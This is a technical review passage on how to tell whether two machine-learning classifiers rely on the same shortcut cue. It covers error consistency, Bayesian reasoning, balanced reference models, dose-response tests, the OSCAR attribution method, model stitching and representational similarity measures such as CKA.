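The usual argument for inferring mechanisms from mistakes comes from Geirhos and colleagues. The same items should be hard for two systems that follow the same strategy, so the systems should make errors on the same items. If they don't, their strategies differ. Geirhos and colleagues add that systems can make similar errors without following similar strategies. Goel and colleagues use the argument to justify comparing language models by their outputs, but they reverse it. Since models with similar mechanisms make similar mistakes, they use similarity of mistakes as a proxy for similarity of mechanisms.

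Shared mistakes can be good evidence, though not proof, that two models use the same mechanism, if models with different mechanisms rarely make the same mistakes. This condition often fails, because hard items, wrong answer keys and tempting wrong options make unrelated models err on the same items.

Inferring different strategies from low error consistency is safer, but it can also fail. For example, error consistency is 0 if one model is perfect, even if the other follows the same strategy slightly less well.

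Two models share a shortcut here if both models' answers depend on it. They need not detect the cue by the same calculation, or have all the same invariances, as Lubana and colleagues' definition of mechanistic similarity requires. For example, if A relies on the background, and B relies on the background and on fences, they share the background shortcut.

### How much a match should count

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the extra premise is worth. Before testing classifiers A and B, a researcher thinks there is a 0.3 probability that both rely on the background. If they do, their responses to a background swap will match with probability 0.9. If they don't, the responses will still match with probability 0.2, because of pasting errors, hard pictures and so on. The responses match. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A and B share the shortcut is now

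$$\frac{0.9\times 0.3}{0.9\times 0.3 + 0.2\times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.41} \approx 0.66.$$

So the shortcut is more likely than not, but there is still a one in three chance that the match has another cause.

Now the researcher adds the control edit with backgrounds of the same kind, and counts only responses that occur under the swap and not under the control. Suppose this cuts the rate of accidental matches from 0.2 to 0.05. The probability becomes

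$$\frac{0.27}{0.27 + 0.05\times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.305} \approx 0.89.$$

Making the test more sensitive would have helped far less. Even if models that share the shortcut always matched, raising 0.9 to 1, the original 0.66 would rise only to 0.68. It is therefore more useful to measure how often models *without* the shortcut match, and to reduce that rate.

The result also depends on the starting probability. If the researcher had picked the background from a long list of possible cues and given it a probability of only 0.05, a match with the control edit would raise that to 0.49.

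If the same editing software leaves the same visible outline around every animal, a pair that matches by accident on one batch of photographs will probably do so on another. Repeating the test is therefore less useful than it would be if accidental matches occurred independently in each batch. In that case, two matches on two batches would raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.90 even without a control. Unedited photographs of cows on beaches would be a better second test.

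### Building the reference models

Researchers can estimate the probabilities in this calculation by training models whose cues are known, then counting how often pairs match when they share the cue and when they don't. If 18 of 20 pairs with a shared cue match, and 10 of 50 pairs without one do, the estimates are 0.9 and 0.2.

For cows and camels, the researcher would train three kinds of reference model:

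- A *balanced model* trains on photographs in which each animal appears on grass and on sand equally often. The background doesn't help it, so it has no incentive to use the background.
- A *skewed model* trains on photographs in which nearly all cows stand on grass and nearly all camels on sand.
- A *cue predictor* trains on the same photographs as the balanced model, but the labels are "grass" and "sand".

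The researcher then gives all of them the same edited photographs as the tested model. A model that relies on the background should respond like the skewed model and unlike the balanced one. It should also switch its answer most often on the photographs where the cue predictor is most confident about the new background. To conclude that A and B share the shortcut, the researcher has to show that both rely on the background.

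The balanced model is the main improvement over simply swapping backgrounds and counting changed answers. It is tested on the same awkward pictures and pasted edges as A, so if it changes 200 answers after a swap, up to 200 of A's changes are no evidence of a shortcut.

The reference models should differ from each other only in their exposure to the cue. That means using the same architecture, the same number of photographs and several random seeds for each kind, since architecture and seed can both affect which answers change. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) uses an especially strict version of this design. Two networks start from identical weights, and at every step one trains on a batch of clean pictures while the other trains on a skewed version of the same batch, for instance with a watermark that reveals the label. Neither the starting weights nor the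 order of the pictures can then explain a difference between them. (The paper also makes the networks share some of their layers, to find out which layers matter for the shortcut.)

A skewed model may not learn the intended cue. It may still rely on the animal, or on the colour green rather than on grass. The researcher has to check by editing the cue, and should discard skewed models whose outputs do not change.

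Nobody outside the company can retrain a commercial language model on balanced data. A researcher could fine-tune a smaller open model to have the shortcut, but that model may already have other shortcuts from its original training, so a match with it would be weaker evidence.

### Varying the dose

The more strongly a cue predicts the label in training, the more a model should rely on it, and evidence of a shortcut is more convincing if it shows this pattern. A researcher can train a series of reference models, varying how strongly the cue predicts the label, and see which ones the tested model resembles. In this invented example, the tested model, A, changes 550 of 1,000 answers when the backgrounds are swapped, and kappa measures how consistently each reference model changes its answer on the same photographs as A.

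| Training photographs with the usual background | Answers changed after the swap | Kappa with A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 40 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 180 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 400 | 0.57 |
| 95% | 540 | 0.74 |
| 99% | 720 | 0.56 |

Model A most resembles the reference model trained at 95%. It is less similar to the one trained at 99%, which changes its answer on many photographs where A keeps its answer.

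Some of the rise is arithmetic, because kappa can't be high when one model changes far fewer answers than the other. A useful control is therefore to train a second series in which another cue, such as a fence, predicts the label at the same five strengths. If those models also came to resemble A under the background swap, the resemblance would not be specific to backgrounds.

A model's reliance on the shortcut may not change evenly with the dose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains that a very large network can learn a shortcut and memorise the training examples that contradict it, so a few exceptions may hardly reduce its reliance. The cue's availability, meaning how easily a network can pick it up, also matters. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann et al., 2024) found that networks trade off how well a feature predicts the label against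 how available it is. Linear models had relatively little bias towards available features, but adding a single hidden layer produced such a bias. An obvious cue with a 75% association could therefore have more influence than a subtle one with 90%. The cue in the reference models should be about as conspicuous as the suspected one.

Researchers who control the tested model's training can vary the dose in that model directly. Most studies of this kind do so, and most of them are about medical images.

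### Encoding a cue and relying on it

Researchers can't change a patient's age in a chest X-ray the way they can swap an image's background. They can instead look for information about age inside the network, but a network can contain this information without using it for its diagnosis. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) aimed to distinguish networks that use information about age from those that only contain it.

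They first froze a network that detects effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and trained a linear probe to predict each patient's age from the network's last hidden layer. The probe was off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age. The effusion network therefore encoded age to some extent.

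To test whether the network relied on age, Brown and colleagues gave it a second output that predicted age and varied the training so that the shared layers encoded age more or less strongly. They trained 125 versions, using five random seeds for each of 25 settings. If the network uses age as a shortcut, the versions that encode age more strongly should have error rates that vary more with the patient's age. The researchers then repeated the procedure with training data in which they had strengthened or removed the link between age and effusion.

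| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Rank correlation of the probe's error with unevenness across ages |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | about none | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Skewed | 11.2 years | −0.67 |

A negative correlation means that versions encoding age more accurately treated ages less evenly. This dose-dependent effect is good evidence that the method detects what it should.

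The study also shows that how well a model encodes age can be a misleading guide to how much it relies on age. Among versions that encoded age about equally well, with probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance varied by about 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on skewed data. Only the versions trained on skewed data seem to have relied on age much.

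In a skin-condition classifier, Brown and colleagues found no clear shortcut for acne, although patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and its performance varied with age. They suggest that acne may look different in older patients, or that the labels may be less reliable for them. They may well be right, but the evidence that acne differs from effusion is weak. The correlation for acne was −0.18 (p = 0.07), hardly different from the −0.22 (p = 0.02) that they counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data. They acknowledge that the method tests whether a shortcut is statistically detectable, not how strong it is.

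It is also hard to say when using age is a shortcut, because many diseases are more common in older people. Brown and colleagues count the use of age as a shortcut only if it makes performance less even across groups without considerably improving it. By that standard, they found a clearer case in a classifier that detects enlarged hearts. The more strongly a version of the network encoded race, the more its performance differed between Black and White patients. Some versions were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the shortcut was not necessary for that accuracy.

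*There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, Goatman and colleagues, 2024) identified the layers in which a shortcut appears, for several shortcuts, datasets and types of network. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence and *prediction depth*, which is roughly the earliest layer from which simple classifiers trained on the activations give the network's final answer. The visual complexity of a shortcut was correlated with how deep in the network it appeared and with how much the network relied on it. A text label stamped on an X-ray may therefore be a poor stand-in for a faint difference spread across the whole image. A reference model should have a planted cue of the same kind as the suspected one.

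In the follow-up *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) instead used a balanced model to train another. They fine-tuned a "teacher" on a small set of carefully chosen images without the shortcut, then trained a "student" on a large skewed set while making its intermediate layers imitate the teacher's. In many cases, the student did about as well as a network trained entirely on unbiased data. The teacher could even be a smaller network of a different design. These results are encouraging for building balanced reference models, because real collections often contain few images that break the association.

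### OSCAR

The most complete use of reference models so far is OSCAR, which Achara and colleagues published in December 2025. It builds on their conference paper *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025), which studied sex and race as shortcuts in detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. OSCAR compares *attribution maps*, which estimate how much each part of a picture contributed to a model's answer, so it does not work from outputs alone. By default, it makes these maps with Grad-CAM, which needs a network's internal activations and gradients.

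The method needs three models: the *test model* under suspicion, a *baseline model* trained for the same task on data balanced for a sensitive attribute such as sex, and an *attribute model* trained to predict that attribute. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Make an attribution map for every test picture and every model.
2. Divide the pictures into regions. These can be squares in a grid, patches that follow the edges in the pictures, or the 95 regions of a brain atlas.
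3. Average the attribution in each region, and rank the regions of each picture from most to least important.
4. Take each region's median rank over all the pictures. This gives one list of ranks per model.
5. Calculate the correlation between the test model's ranks and the attribute model's ranks that remains after accounting for the baseline model's ranks.

This last quantity is a *partial correlation*. The baseline is necessary because a hair-colour classifier and a gender classifier will both tend to favour the middle of the picture over the corners, and that similarity has nothing to do with a shortcut. If $r_{TA}$, $r_{TB}$ and $r_{AB}$ are the ordinary correlations between the test (T), attribute (A) and baseline (B) models, the partial correlation is

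$$\rho_{TA\cdot B} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}.$$

Suppose $r_{TA}$ and $r_{AB}$ are both 0.6. The partial correlation is 0.43 if the test model's correlation with the baseline is 0.5, but falls to 0.12 if that correlation is 0.95, because the baseline then accounts for most of what the test and attribute models have in common.

Achara and colleagues planted very strong shortcuts in their test models. For the face and X-ray tasks, 4,975 of the 5,000 training pictures in each class had the same sex. In the brain scans, only four men were healthy and only two women had Alzheimer's disease. The partial correlations were high throughout:

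| Dataset | Task | Attribute | ResNet-50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | Blond hair or not | Gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Effusion or not | Sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| ADNI (brain scans) | Alzheimer's disease or not | Sex | 0.89 | not tested |

The ranges cover different ways of dividing the pictures. The results were also stable when the researchers retrained the models from new random seeds.

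A simpler check, measuring accuracy for each group on a balanced test set, had already exposed the shortcuts in the faces and X-rays. The ResNet-50 test model was right on only 21% of faces in its worst combination of hair colour and gender, and on 26% of X-rays in its worst combination of diagnosis and sex. OSCAR adds to this by showing where in the picture the shortcut may lie. It scores each region by how much it adds to the partial correlation. The highest scores were around the lower part of the face for faces but spread widely for X-rays, perhaps because breast tissue casts a broad shadow.

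For the dose-response test, Achara and colleagues raised the number of exceptions in the training data from 25 per class to 2,000, or 40% of the whole set. Accuracy in the worst group rose and the partial correlation fell, towards zero for X-rays and below zero for faces. A linear probe would have missed most of this change. A probe on the ResNet-50 for faces scored 0.982 at predicting gender when the shortcut was strongest and 0.972 in the balanced baseline, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The small difference between these scores supports Brown and colleagues' point about encoding.

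Achara and colleagues interpret the negative values for faces as the test model actively departing from the gender model, and take this as a sign that the gender cues are localised. But negative values could also appear without a shortcut. A model that judges hair colour properly should rank the hair high and the lower face low, roughly the opposite of a gender model. Suppose two balanced models, trained in the same way from different seeds, have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and −0.5 with the gender model. If one serves as the test model and the other as the baseline, the partial correlation is −0.13, although neither uses a shortcut. Zero is therefore not quite the right point of comparison, and putting a second balanced model in the test model's place would show what score to expect without a shortcut.

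The significance test, which shuffles the regions, probably overstates significance too. For images of this size, the last convolutional block of a ResNet-50 has only 7 × 7 positions, so neighbouring squares in a fine grid get nearly the same attribution and aren't independent evidence.

The best evidence that the maps found something real comes from an intervention in which Achara and colleagues reduced the weight of regions associated with the shortcut and increased the weight of regions associated with the task, without retraining the network. For the ResNet-50 on faces, accuracy in the worst group rose from 21% to 75%, while shuffled versions of the map left it at 21% on average. The gain for InceptionV3 on faces was smaller, from 17% to 38%, and shuffled maps reached 27%. On X-rays, the ResNet-50 improved little and InceptionV3 did not improve. The maps are therefore convincing only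 for the ResNet-50 on faces, where the cue was compact and the faces were well aligned.

OSCAR assumes that a given region shows roughly the same thing in every picture. Because it takes the median over all pictures, it can miss a shortcut that a model uses on only some of them. Two models may also rely on the same region but use different features in it.

The same three models would also allow a comparison that uses only their outputs. For each X-ray in a balanced test set, a researcher could take the test model's probability of effusion and remove the part that the baseline model's probability predicts. The researcher could then check whether, across the set, the remainder rises or falls with the attribute model's probability that the patient is male. With two test models, the researcher could check whether both remainders change in the same direction. This method would not produce a map,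 but it would work on a commercial model if the interface returned probabilities and the researcher could train the other two models.

### When models match without sharing a shortcut

A second cue may change along with the suspected one. Moving a cow from grass to sand also turns the background from green to yellow, so A might rely on colour and B on the texture of grass, and both would change their answers. Testing with greyed-out grass and with sand tinted green varies the two cues separately. If A responds only to the colour and B only to the texture, they have different shortcuts. Both will fail on cows at the beach, but only A will fail on cows in dry, yellow grass.

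The edit may also damage a feature that a model is right to use. Networks that detect a collapsed lung can learn to rely on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat it. Painting over the drain could hide the faint edge of the lung that a good radiologist looks for, so two sound models might both change their answers. The balanced model should keep its answer when only the drain is gone, so it can be used to check the edit. Radiologists can also label the edited images without seeing the originals. If the balanced model often changes its answer, or the radiologists' labels often differ from those for the originals, the edit has removed more than the cue.

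### When models share a shortcut without matching

Two models can rely on the same cue but need different amounts of it. Suppose a researcher replaces half of each background with sand. Model A changes 400 of 1,000 answers, and model B changes only 60, all on photographs where A also changes. Kappa is 0.17, the most it can be with such different rates, even though both models may be responding to the sand. To check, the researcher can replace a quarter of the background, then half, then three quarters, then all of it, and record the point at which each model switches. If B switches later than A but the photographs come in much the same order for both, the models probably share a cue but have different thresholds. Comparing shifts in the models' output probabilities gives similar information with fewer edits.

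Another cue can also hide the shared one, as when B relies on both grass and fences and a fence remains after the grass is removed. The researcher can analyze photographs without fences separately, or remove both cues together. Comparing the results of removing both with those of removing only the fence shows whether B responds to the missing grass or just to the missing fence. If the other cue is unknown, searching for probe inputs on which A and B disagree may reveal it.

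These problems make a failure to match hard to interpret. In the invented example, models that share the shortcut fail to match only 10% of the time, so a mismatch without the control edit would lower the probability of a shared shortcut from 0.3 to 0.05. If different thresholds and hidden cues made such models fail to match half the time, the same mismatch would lower the probability only to 0.21.

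## What outputs leave open and what internal evidence adds

Two models that agree on every input in a test may still disagree on inputs the test left out, and they may compute their shared answers in different ways. Testing more inputs, or better-chosen ones, helps find those disagreements. A researcher needs the models' weights or activations to find out how they compute their answers, and even that evidence can be misleading.

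### What a finite sample can rule out

If two models disagree on a share $d$ of inputs, they agree on all of $n$ randomly drawn inputs with probability $(1-d)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on $d$ when a test finds no disagreement:

$$d \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 inputs the bound is about 0.1%, and a single disagreement would raise it to about 0.16%. The bound holds only for the distribution the inputs were drawn from, and 3,000 benchmark questions are not a random sample of what people ask a language model.

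Such a test can easily miss rare cues. Suppose one chest X-ray in 10,000 shows an unusual metal token, and the token reverses one model's diagnosis but not the other's. The chance that 3,000 random X-rays include at least one with the token is $1 - 0.9999^{3000}$, or about 26%. The token causes disagreement on only 0.01% of X-rays, well within the bound. But at a hospital that puts the token on every scan, the two models would disagree about nearly every patient.

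Collecting 3,000 X-rays with the token by random sampling would take about 30 million X-rays. Adding the token to 3,000 ordinary X-rays is far easier. If the models still never disagree, the 0.1% bound applies to X-rays edited in this way. However, someone has to suspect the token first. Generated probe inputs can help identify candidates, but two models can also differ on inputs that no efficient search would find.

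### Same outputs, different weights

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ inside, as Braun and colleagues' two-layer linear networks do. The difference matters when the weights change. The smallest example has one weight per layer, so that $\hat{y} = w_2 w_1 x$. Network 1 has $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, and network 2 has $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. Both return their input. The table shows what happens if each network either has every weight shifted by 0.1 or takes one step of gradient descent towards returning 2 for an input of 1. The gradient step uses a learning rate of 0.01 and half the squared error as the loss.

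| Output for an input of 1 | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1 | 1 |
| After adding 0.1 to each weight | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| After one training step towards 2 | 1.02 | 2.00 |

After one step, network 2 has learned the new task almost completely, while network 1 has hardly started. For small steps, the learning speed is proportional to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is 2 for network 1 and about 100 for network 2.

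This could affect which shortcuts a model learns. Suppose two classifiers have identical outputs, so no output test can tell them apart. Each has one path through the network for the animal and another for the background. In one classifier the background path has lopsided weights like network 2's, and in the other the animal path does. If somebody then fine-tunes both on photographs in which either cue predicts the label, each will probably come to rely more on the cue whose path has the lopsided weights.

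For noise, Braun and colleagues derive the general result. Let the columns of $X$ be the $P$ training inputs, and let $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ be the sum of a matrix's squared entries. With suitably scaled random noise in both layers of a network that fits its training data as well as possible, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\Big(\|W_1X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2 + c\Big),$$

where $c$ doesn't depend on which of the equally good solutions the network has. The loss is therefore lowest for networks with small activations and small output weights. Noise in the *input*, with variance $\sigma^2$, instead adds $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|W_2W_1\|_F^2$. That term depends only on the product of the layers, which is the function the network computes, so input noise can't separate networks that compute the same function everywhere. It can separate networks that match on the training data but respond differently to changes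 that never occur in those data.

Braun and colleagues found much the same pattern in nonlinear networks that classify handwritten digits. They rewrote trained networks in several ways that left their outputs on the data unchanged. They rescaled neurons, added neurons with no effect on the output, duplicated neurons and halved their outgoing weights, or altered the weights on input directions that never vary in the data, such as a pixel that is always black. Under weight noise, networks with any of the first three changes lost accuracy faster than the originals, though duplication did less harm because some of the noise averaged out. Networks with altered input weights were as robust to weight noise as the originals but less robust to input noise.

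A researcher with black-box access can add noise to images, and so could catch differences in how models respond to noisy images. Testing how models respond to noise in their weights requires access to the weights. Differences in that response could matter in practice when a company compresses a model by rounding its weights, which also perturbs them.

### Joining two networks

A useful internal comparison should ignore harmless differences, such as a rescaled neuron, but detect differences in the cues that two networks use. *Stitching* is an attempt to do this. The researcher takes the first layers of one network, $f$, and the last layers of another, $g$, and joins them with a small new layer $T$:

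$$h(x) = g_{\text{end}}\big(T(f_{\text{front}}(x))\big)$$

The old layers stay fixed, and only $T$ is trained, usually on the task that both networks perform. $T$ is normally an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), which limits how much of the task it can perform itself. If the stitched network is about as accurate as $g$, researchers usually conclude that the two networks have compatible representations at that point. Two linear networks that differ only by an invertible matrix $Q$ can be stitched with no loss of accuracy, because $T$ can learn $Q^{-1}$.

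Stitching requires access to both networks' layers, but surveys usually class it as a functional measure because its score comes from the stitched network's outputs rather than from comparing the shapes that the activations form.

The cow and camel classifiers show how stitching can fail. Suppose the front of A produces a single number, 1 for grass and 0 for sand, and the end of C takes a number that is 1 if the animal has a hump and 0 if it doesn't. The stitching layer $T(z) = 1 - z$ turns "grass" into "no hump". C's last layers then output "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, so the stitched network is 95% accurate on the original photographs, the same as C. By the usual standard, A and C are fully compatible, even though they rely on different cues.

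Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found the same thing in real networks. They gave each handwritten digit its own background colour, so that a network could classify the images by colour or by shape. They trained one ResNet-18 on images in which only the shape predicted the label and another on images in which only the colour did. They then stitched the front of the colour network to the end of the shape network with a new layer, which they trained on images where both cues predicted the label. At all five positions they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network on its own.

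One objection is that the colour network's layers might still pass on information about shape, even though the network doesn't need it. Smith and colleagues therefore repeated the test with plain coloured squares, which contained no digits. Stitching these images through a colour network into a network trained only on greyscale digits still gave 100% accuracy at every position. The test also worked when they replaced the front network's activations with ten clusters of random numbers, one per class.

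Harder tasks with ResNet-50s gave similar results. The table gives accuracies for stitching just before the final layer. "Stylised ImageNet" consists of ImageNet photographs repainted so that their texture no longer reveals the object, which pushes a network towards using shape.

| Front | End | Stitched network | Comparison figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network | Stylised ImageNet network | 74.3% | 60.2% |
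| Stylised ImageNet network | ImageNet network | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet network, ten classes | Birdsong network | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Random clusters | ImageNet network | 100% | 76.1% |

The comparison figure is the end network's accuracy on its own task, except in the top row, where it is the stylised network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

Smith and colleagues argue that stitching works when the front network sorts inputs into well-separated clusters, whatever information it used to sort them. Accuracy fell when they added more noise to the random clusters, making them overlap. The tests with coloured squares, birdsong and random numbers depart from normal practice, since $T$ learns a task that the end network was never meant for, but they still clearly show that stitching can succeed without shared information.

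### When the stitching layer cheats

In *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity identify another problem, which arises even within one network. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and stitched layers together, both within a network and between networks that differed only in their starting weights. A sensible similarity measure should rate each layer most similar to itself or, across networks, to its counterpart.

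They compared two ways of fitting $T$. *Task loss matching*, the usual method, trains $T$ to make the stitched network accurate. *Direct matching* chooses $T$ to bring the front network's transformed activations as close as possible to the end network's normal activations at that point. The table also includes *linear CKA* (centered kernel alignment) for comparison, a representational measure of whether pairs of inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other.

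| Correct layer identified | ResNet, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet, other network | Transformer, other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Random guessing would pick the right layer 12.5% of the time for the ResNets, where there are eight layers to choose from, and 8.3% of the time for the transformers, where there are twelve. So neither kind of stitching could reliably match layers between transformers.

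Task loss matching failed within a network partly because many pairs of layers scored close to 100%, so tiny differences decided which layer scored highest. These near-ties are themselves a problem, because early and late layers are thought to do very different jobs. In a ResNet-18, feeding the output of the eighth block back in after the first preserved nearly all of the accuracy.

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that $T$ was producing activations that the end network never has in normal use but that still led to the right answers. To check, they trained a detector for each layer to recognise unusual activations. In most cases, the detectors could separate the activations produced by task loss matching from normal ones, often perfectly. But when direct matching gave a high score, its activations looked normal.

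Researchers disagree about what a failed stitch shows. Balogh and Jelasity still consider task loss matching suitable for showing that two networks are *not* similar, since it fails even with so much freedom. Smith and colleagues think a failure is inconclusive, because training may not have found a good $T$, or one network may separate its classes less well. They think the stitch from the stylised network to the ImageNet network failed mainly because the stylised network is less accurate. A failure seems worth taking seriously only if the networks are about equally accurate and the stitch fails under several training settings.

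### Stitching with images that one network can't tell apart

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, try to repair the method by changing the images on which $T$ learns. They borrow the idea behind metamers and shared-invariance tests:

1. For each training image, build a synthetic image that gives the front network nearly the same activations at the joint.
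2. Show the synthetic image to the complete end network and record its outputs or activations.
3. Train $T$ so that the stitched network reproduces them.
4. On ordinary test images, measure how closely the stitched network's output probabilities agree with the end network's.

A synthetic version of a cow on grass, built for the front of A, may not contain a recognisable cow, so C will not reliably output "cow" for it. $T$ then has no consistent rule to learn that maps grass to "no hump", so the stitch between A and C should fail, which is the correct result.

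Training $T$ on the original labels would defeat the purpose, because the front network can hardly distinguish the synthetic images from the originals and the labels would be the same. Athanasiadis and colleagues ran this version as a check, and it behaved much like ordinary stitching. This suggests that the synthetic images preserved the information the front network uses.

The main experiment stitched four front networks to the same CIFAR-10 end network: the end network itself, a copy with different starting weights, one trained with a different method, and one trained on images with added pixels whose colour revealed the class. The pixel network was barely better than chance on images without the pixels, but it still scored high in the deeper layers under ordinary stitching, even with direct matching. With the synthetic images, its score quickly fell to chance. Scores fell more sharply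 the more the front network differed from the end network.

They also tested whether $T$ would use a cue that neither network had learned. The front network was trained on ten ImageNet classes and the end network on CIFAR-10, both without the coloured pixels. Ordinary stitching on images with the pixels still used them. The new method greatly reduced this effect, often to almost nothing. In a third experiment, ordinary direct matching found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples were similar to ordinary networks, but the new method revealed clear differences between them. Pairs of robust networks were more similar than any other pairing.

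These results are promising, and they held for other architectures and larger images. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a true measure of functional similarity to check the results against, so they judge the method by whether its results match reasonable expectations. They tested only image classifiers. Networks that differ only in starting weights already score lower than a network stitched to itself, so a low score should be compared with the scores of such pairs before it is treated as evidence of different cues. The most informative test for shared shortcuts would pair two networks separately trained to use the pixels. That pair should score much higher than the pixel network did with the ordinary one.

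### Comparing activations directly

Representational measures compare activations without training anything on the task, so they avoid the problems a stitching layer can introduce. There are dozens of these measures, and *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 of them on networks for images, text and graphs. One of its six tests concerns planted shortcuts. For images, the shortcut was a small coloured dot in a random place, with a different colour for each class. For text, it was an extra token that gave away the label, and for graphs, it was a copy of the label among each node's features.

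They trained three groups of five networks for each task. In one group the shortcut was uninformative or nearly so, in another it always revealed the correct label, and in the third it did so part of the time. They then gave all 15 networks the same test inputs with random shortcuts and compared activations in the last hidden layer. A good similarity measure should rate two networks from the same group as more alike than two from different groups. Each measure's score is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Since 30 of the 105 pairs come from the same group, random ratings would score about 0.29.

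| Measure | ResNet-18, images | BERT, film reviews | GraphSAGE, graph of photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard similarity | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Singular value CCA | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

(Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, Jaccard similarity compares which inputs are nearest neighbours, and the two versions of CCA, or canonical correlation analysis, look for correlated directions.)

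Many measures separated the image networks perfectly, but none did well on BERT. The BERT networks started from different pretrained copies, and differences between those copies may have hidden the effect of the shortcut. That can't be the whole explanation, because the networks based on ALBERT, a variant of BERT, all started from one copy, and CKA scored only 0.58 on film reviews and 0.63 on sentence pairs. With SmolLM2, a newer language model with 1.7 billion parameters, CKA reached 0.87 and 0.94. Results can also differ between two designs on the same data. On the graph of photos, CKA scored 1.00 for GraphSAGE but 0.28, no better than chance, for a GCN, another kind of graph network.

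No measure did best throughout the benchmark. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Before using one of these measures to look for shortcuts, a researcher should therefore check that it can detect a planted shortcut in reference models of the same kind.

The shortcut test is also limited because the representational measures had to detect a difference that an output test had already found. To confirm that the three groups differed, Klabunde and colleagues measured each network's accuracy on inputs with uninformative shortcuts, and they dropped groups that this did not separate well. The groups also differed in how strongly they relied on one shortcut. Distinguishing two networks that rely equally strongly on different shortcuts would be harder and closer to the usual problem.

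Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision networks on 20 datasets to test how well internal measures track output similarity in general. Across pairs of networks, the correlation with output similarity averaged 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.30 for linear predictivity (how well one network's activations predict the other's by regression) and 0.22 for CCA. The output measures also agreed with one another more (average correlation 0.85) than the internal measures did (0.58).

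The higher figures probably make the internal measures look better than they are. Some of the 19 networks were untrained, and these are easy to tell from trained ones. Bo and colleagues also obtained each network's outputs by training a new linear classifier on its activations, so the output similarity is not independent of the internal similarity.

The weak result for linear predictivity fits Braun and colleagues' analysis. In their linear networks, regression scores depended mostly on whether each network's activations carried information irrelevant to the task, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. Activations with this extra information can predict activations without it well, but prediction in the other direction is poor.

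### Which internal evidence goes with which output test

A well-controlled perturbation tests directly whether two models share a shortcut, so a low CKA score is no reason to overturn its result. Two networks can respond to the same patch of grass through quite different activations. A high CKA score is equally unable to rescue a claim of shared reliance if only one network changes its answers when the grass disappears. Internal evidence is more useful for questions that a particular output test leaves open:

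| Output result | Open question | Internal evidence that can help |
|---|---|---|
| No disagreement on a random sample | Do the models respond differently to a rare cue? | Internal features that respond to something irrelevant, which a researcher can then add to ordinary inputs |
| Both models change their answers when a cue changes | Do they use the same part of it? | Attribution maps, or stitching with synthetic images |
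| Neither model changes its answers when a cue changes | Could they come to rely on it after more training? | A linear probe for the cue, followed by fine-tuning copies of both models |
| The models agree on everything tested | Will they still agree after compression? | Adding noise to the weights, or compressing copies, and repeating the output tests |
| The models respond differently to a cue | Where in the networks does the difference arise? | Direct matching or a representational measure, layer by layer |

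Linear probe results need careful interpretation, because Brown and colleagues' chest X-ray networks encoded age about equally well whether or not they relied on it much. If a probe detects the cue, later training could exploit it, but only the fine-tuned copies can show whether that happens. The network may also encode the cue in a form that a linear classifier can't read, so a negative result doesn't rule the cue out.

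Most of these findings also need a new output test to confirm them. For example, A and B might both change their answers when the background changes, while attribution maps highlight the grass for A but the fence for B. The researcher can check this difference by removing the grass and the fence separately.
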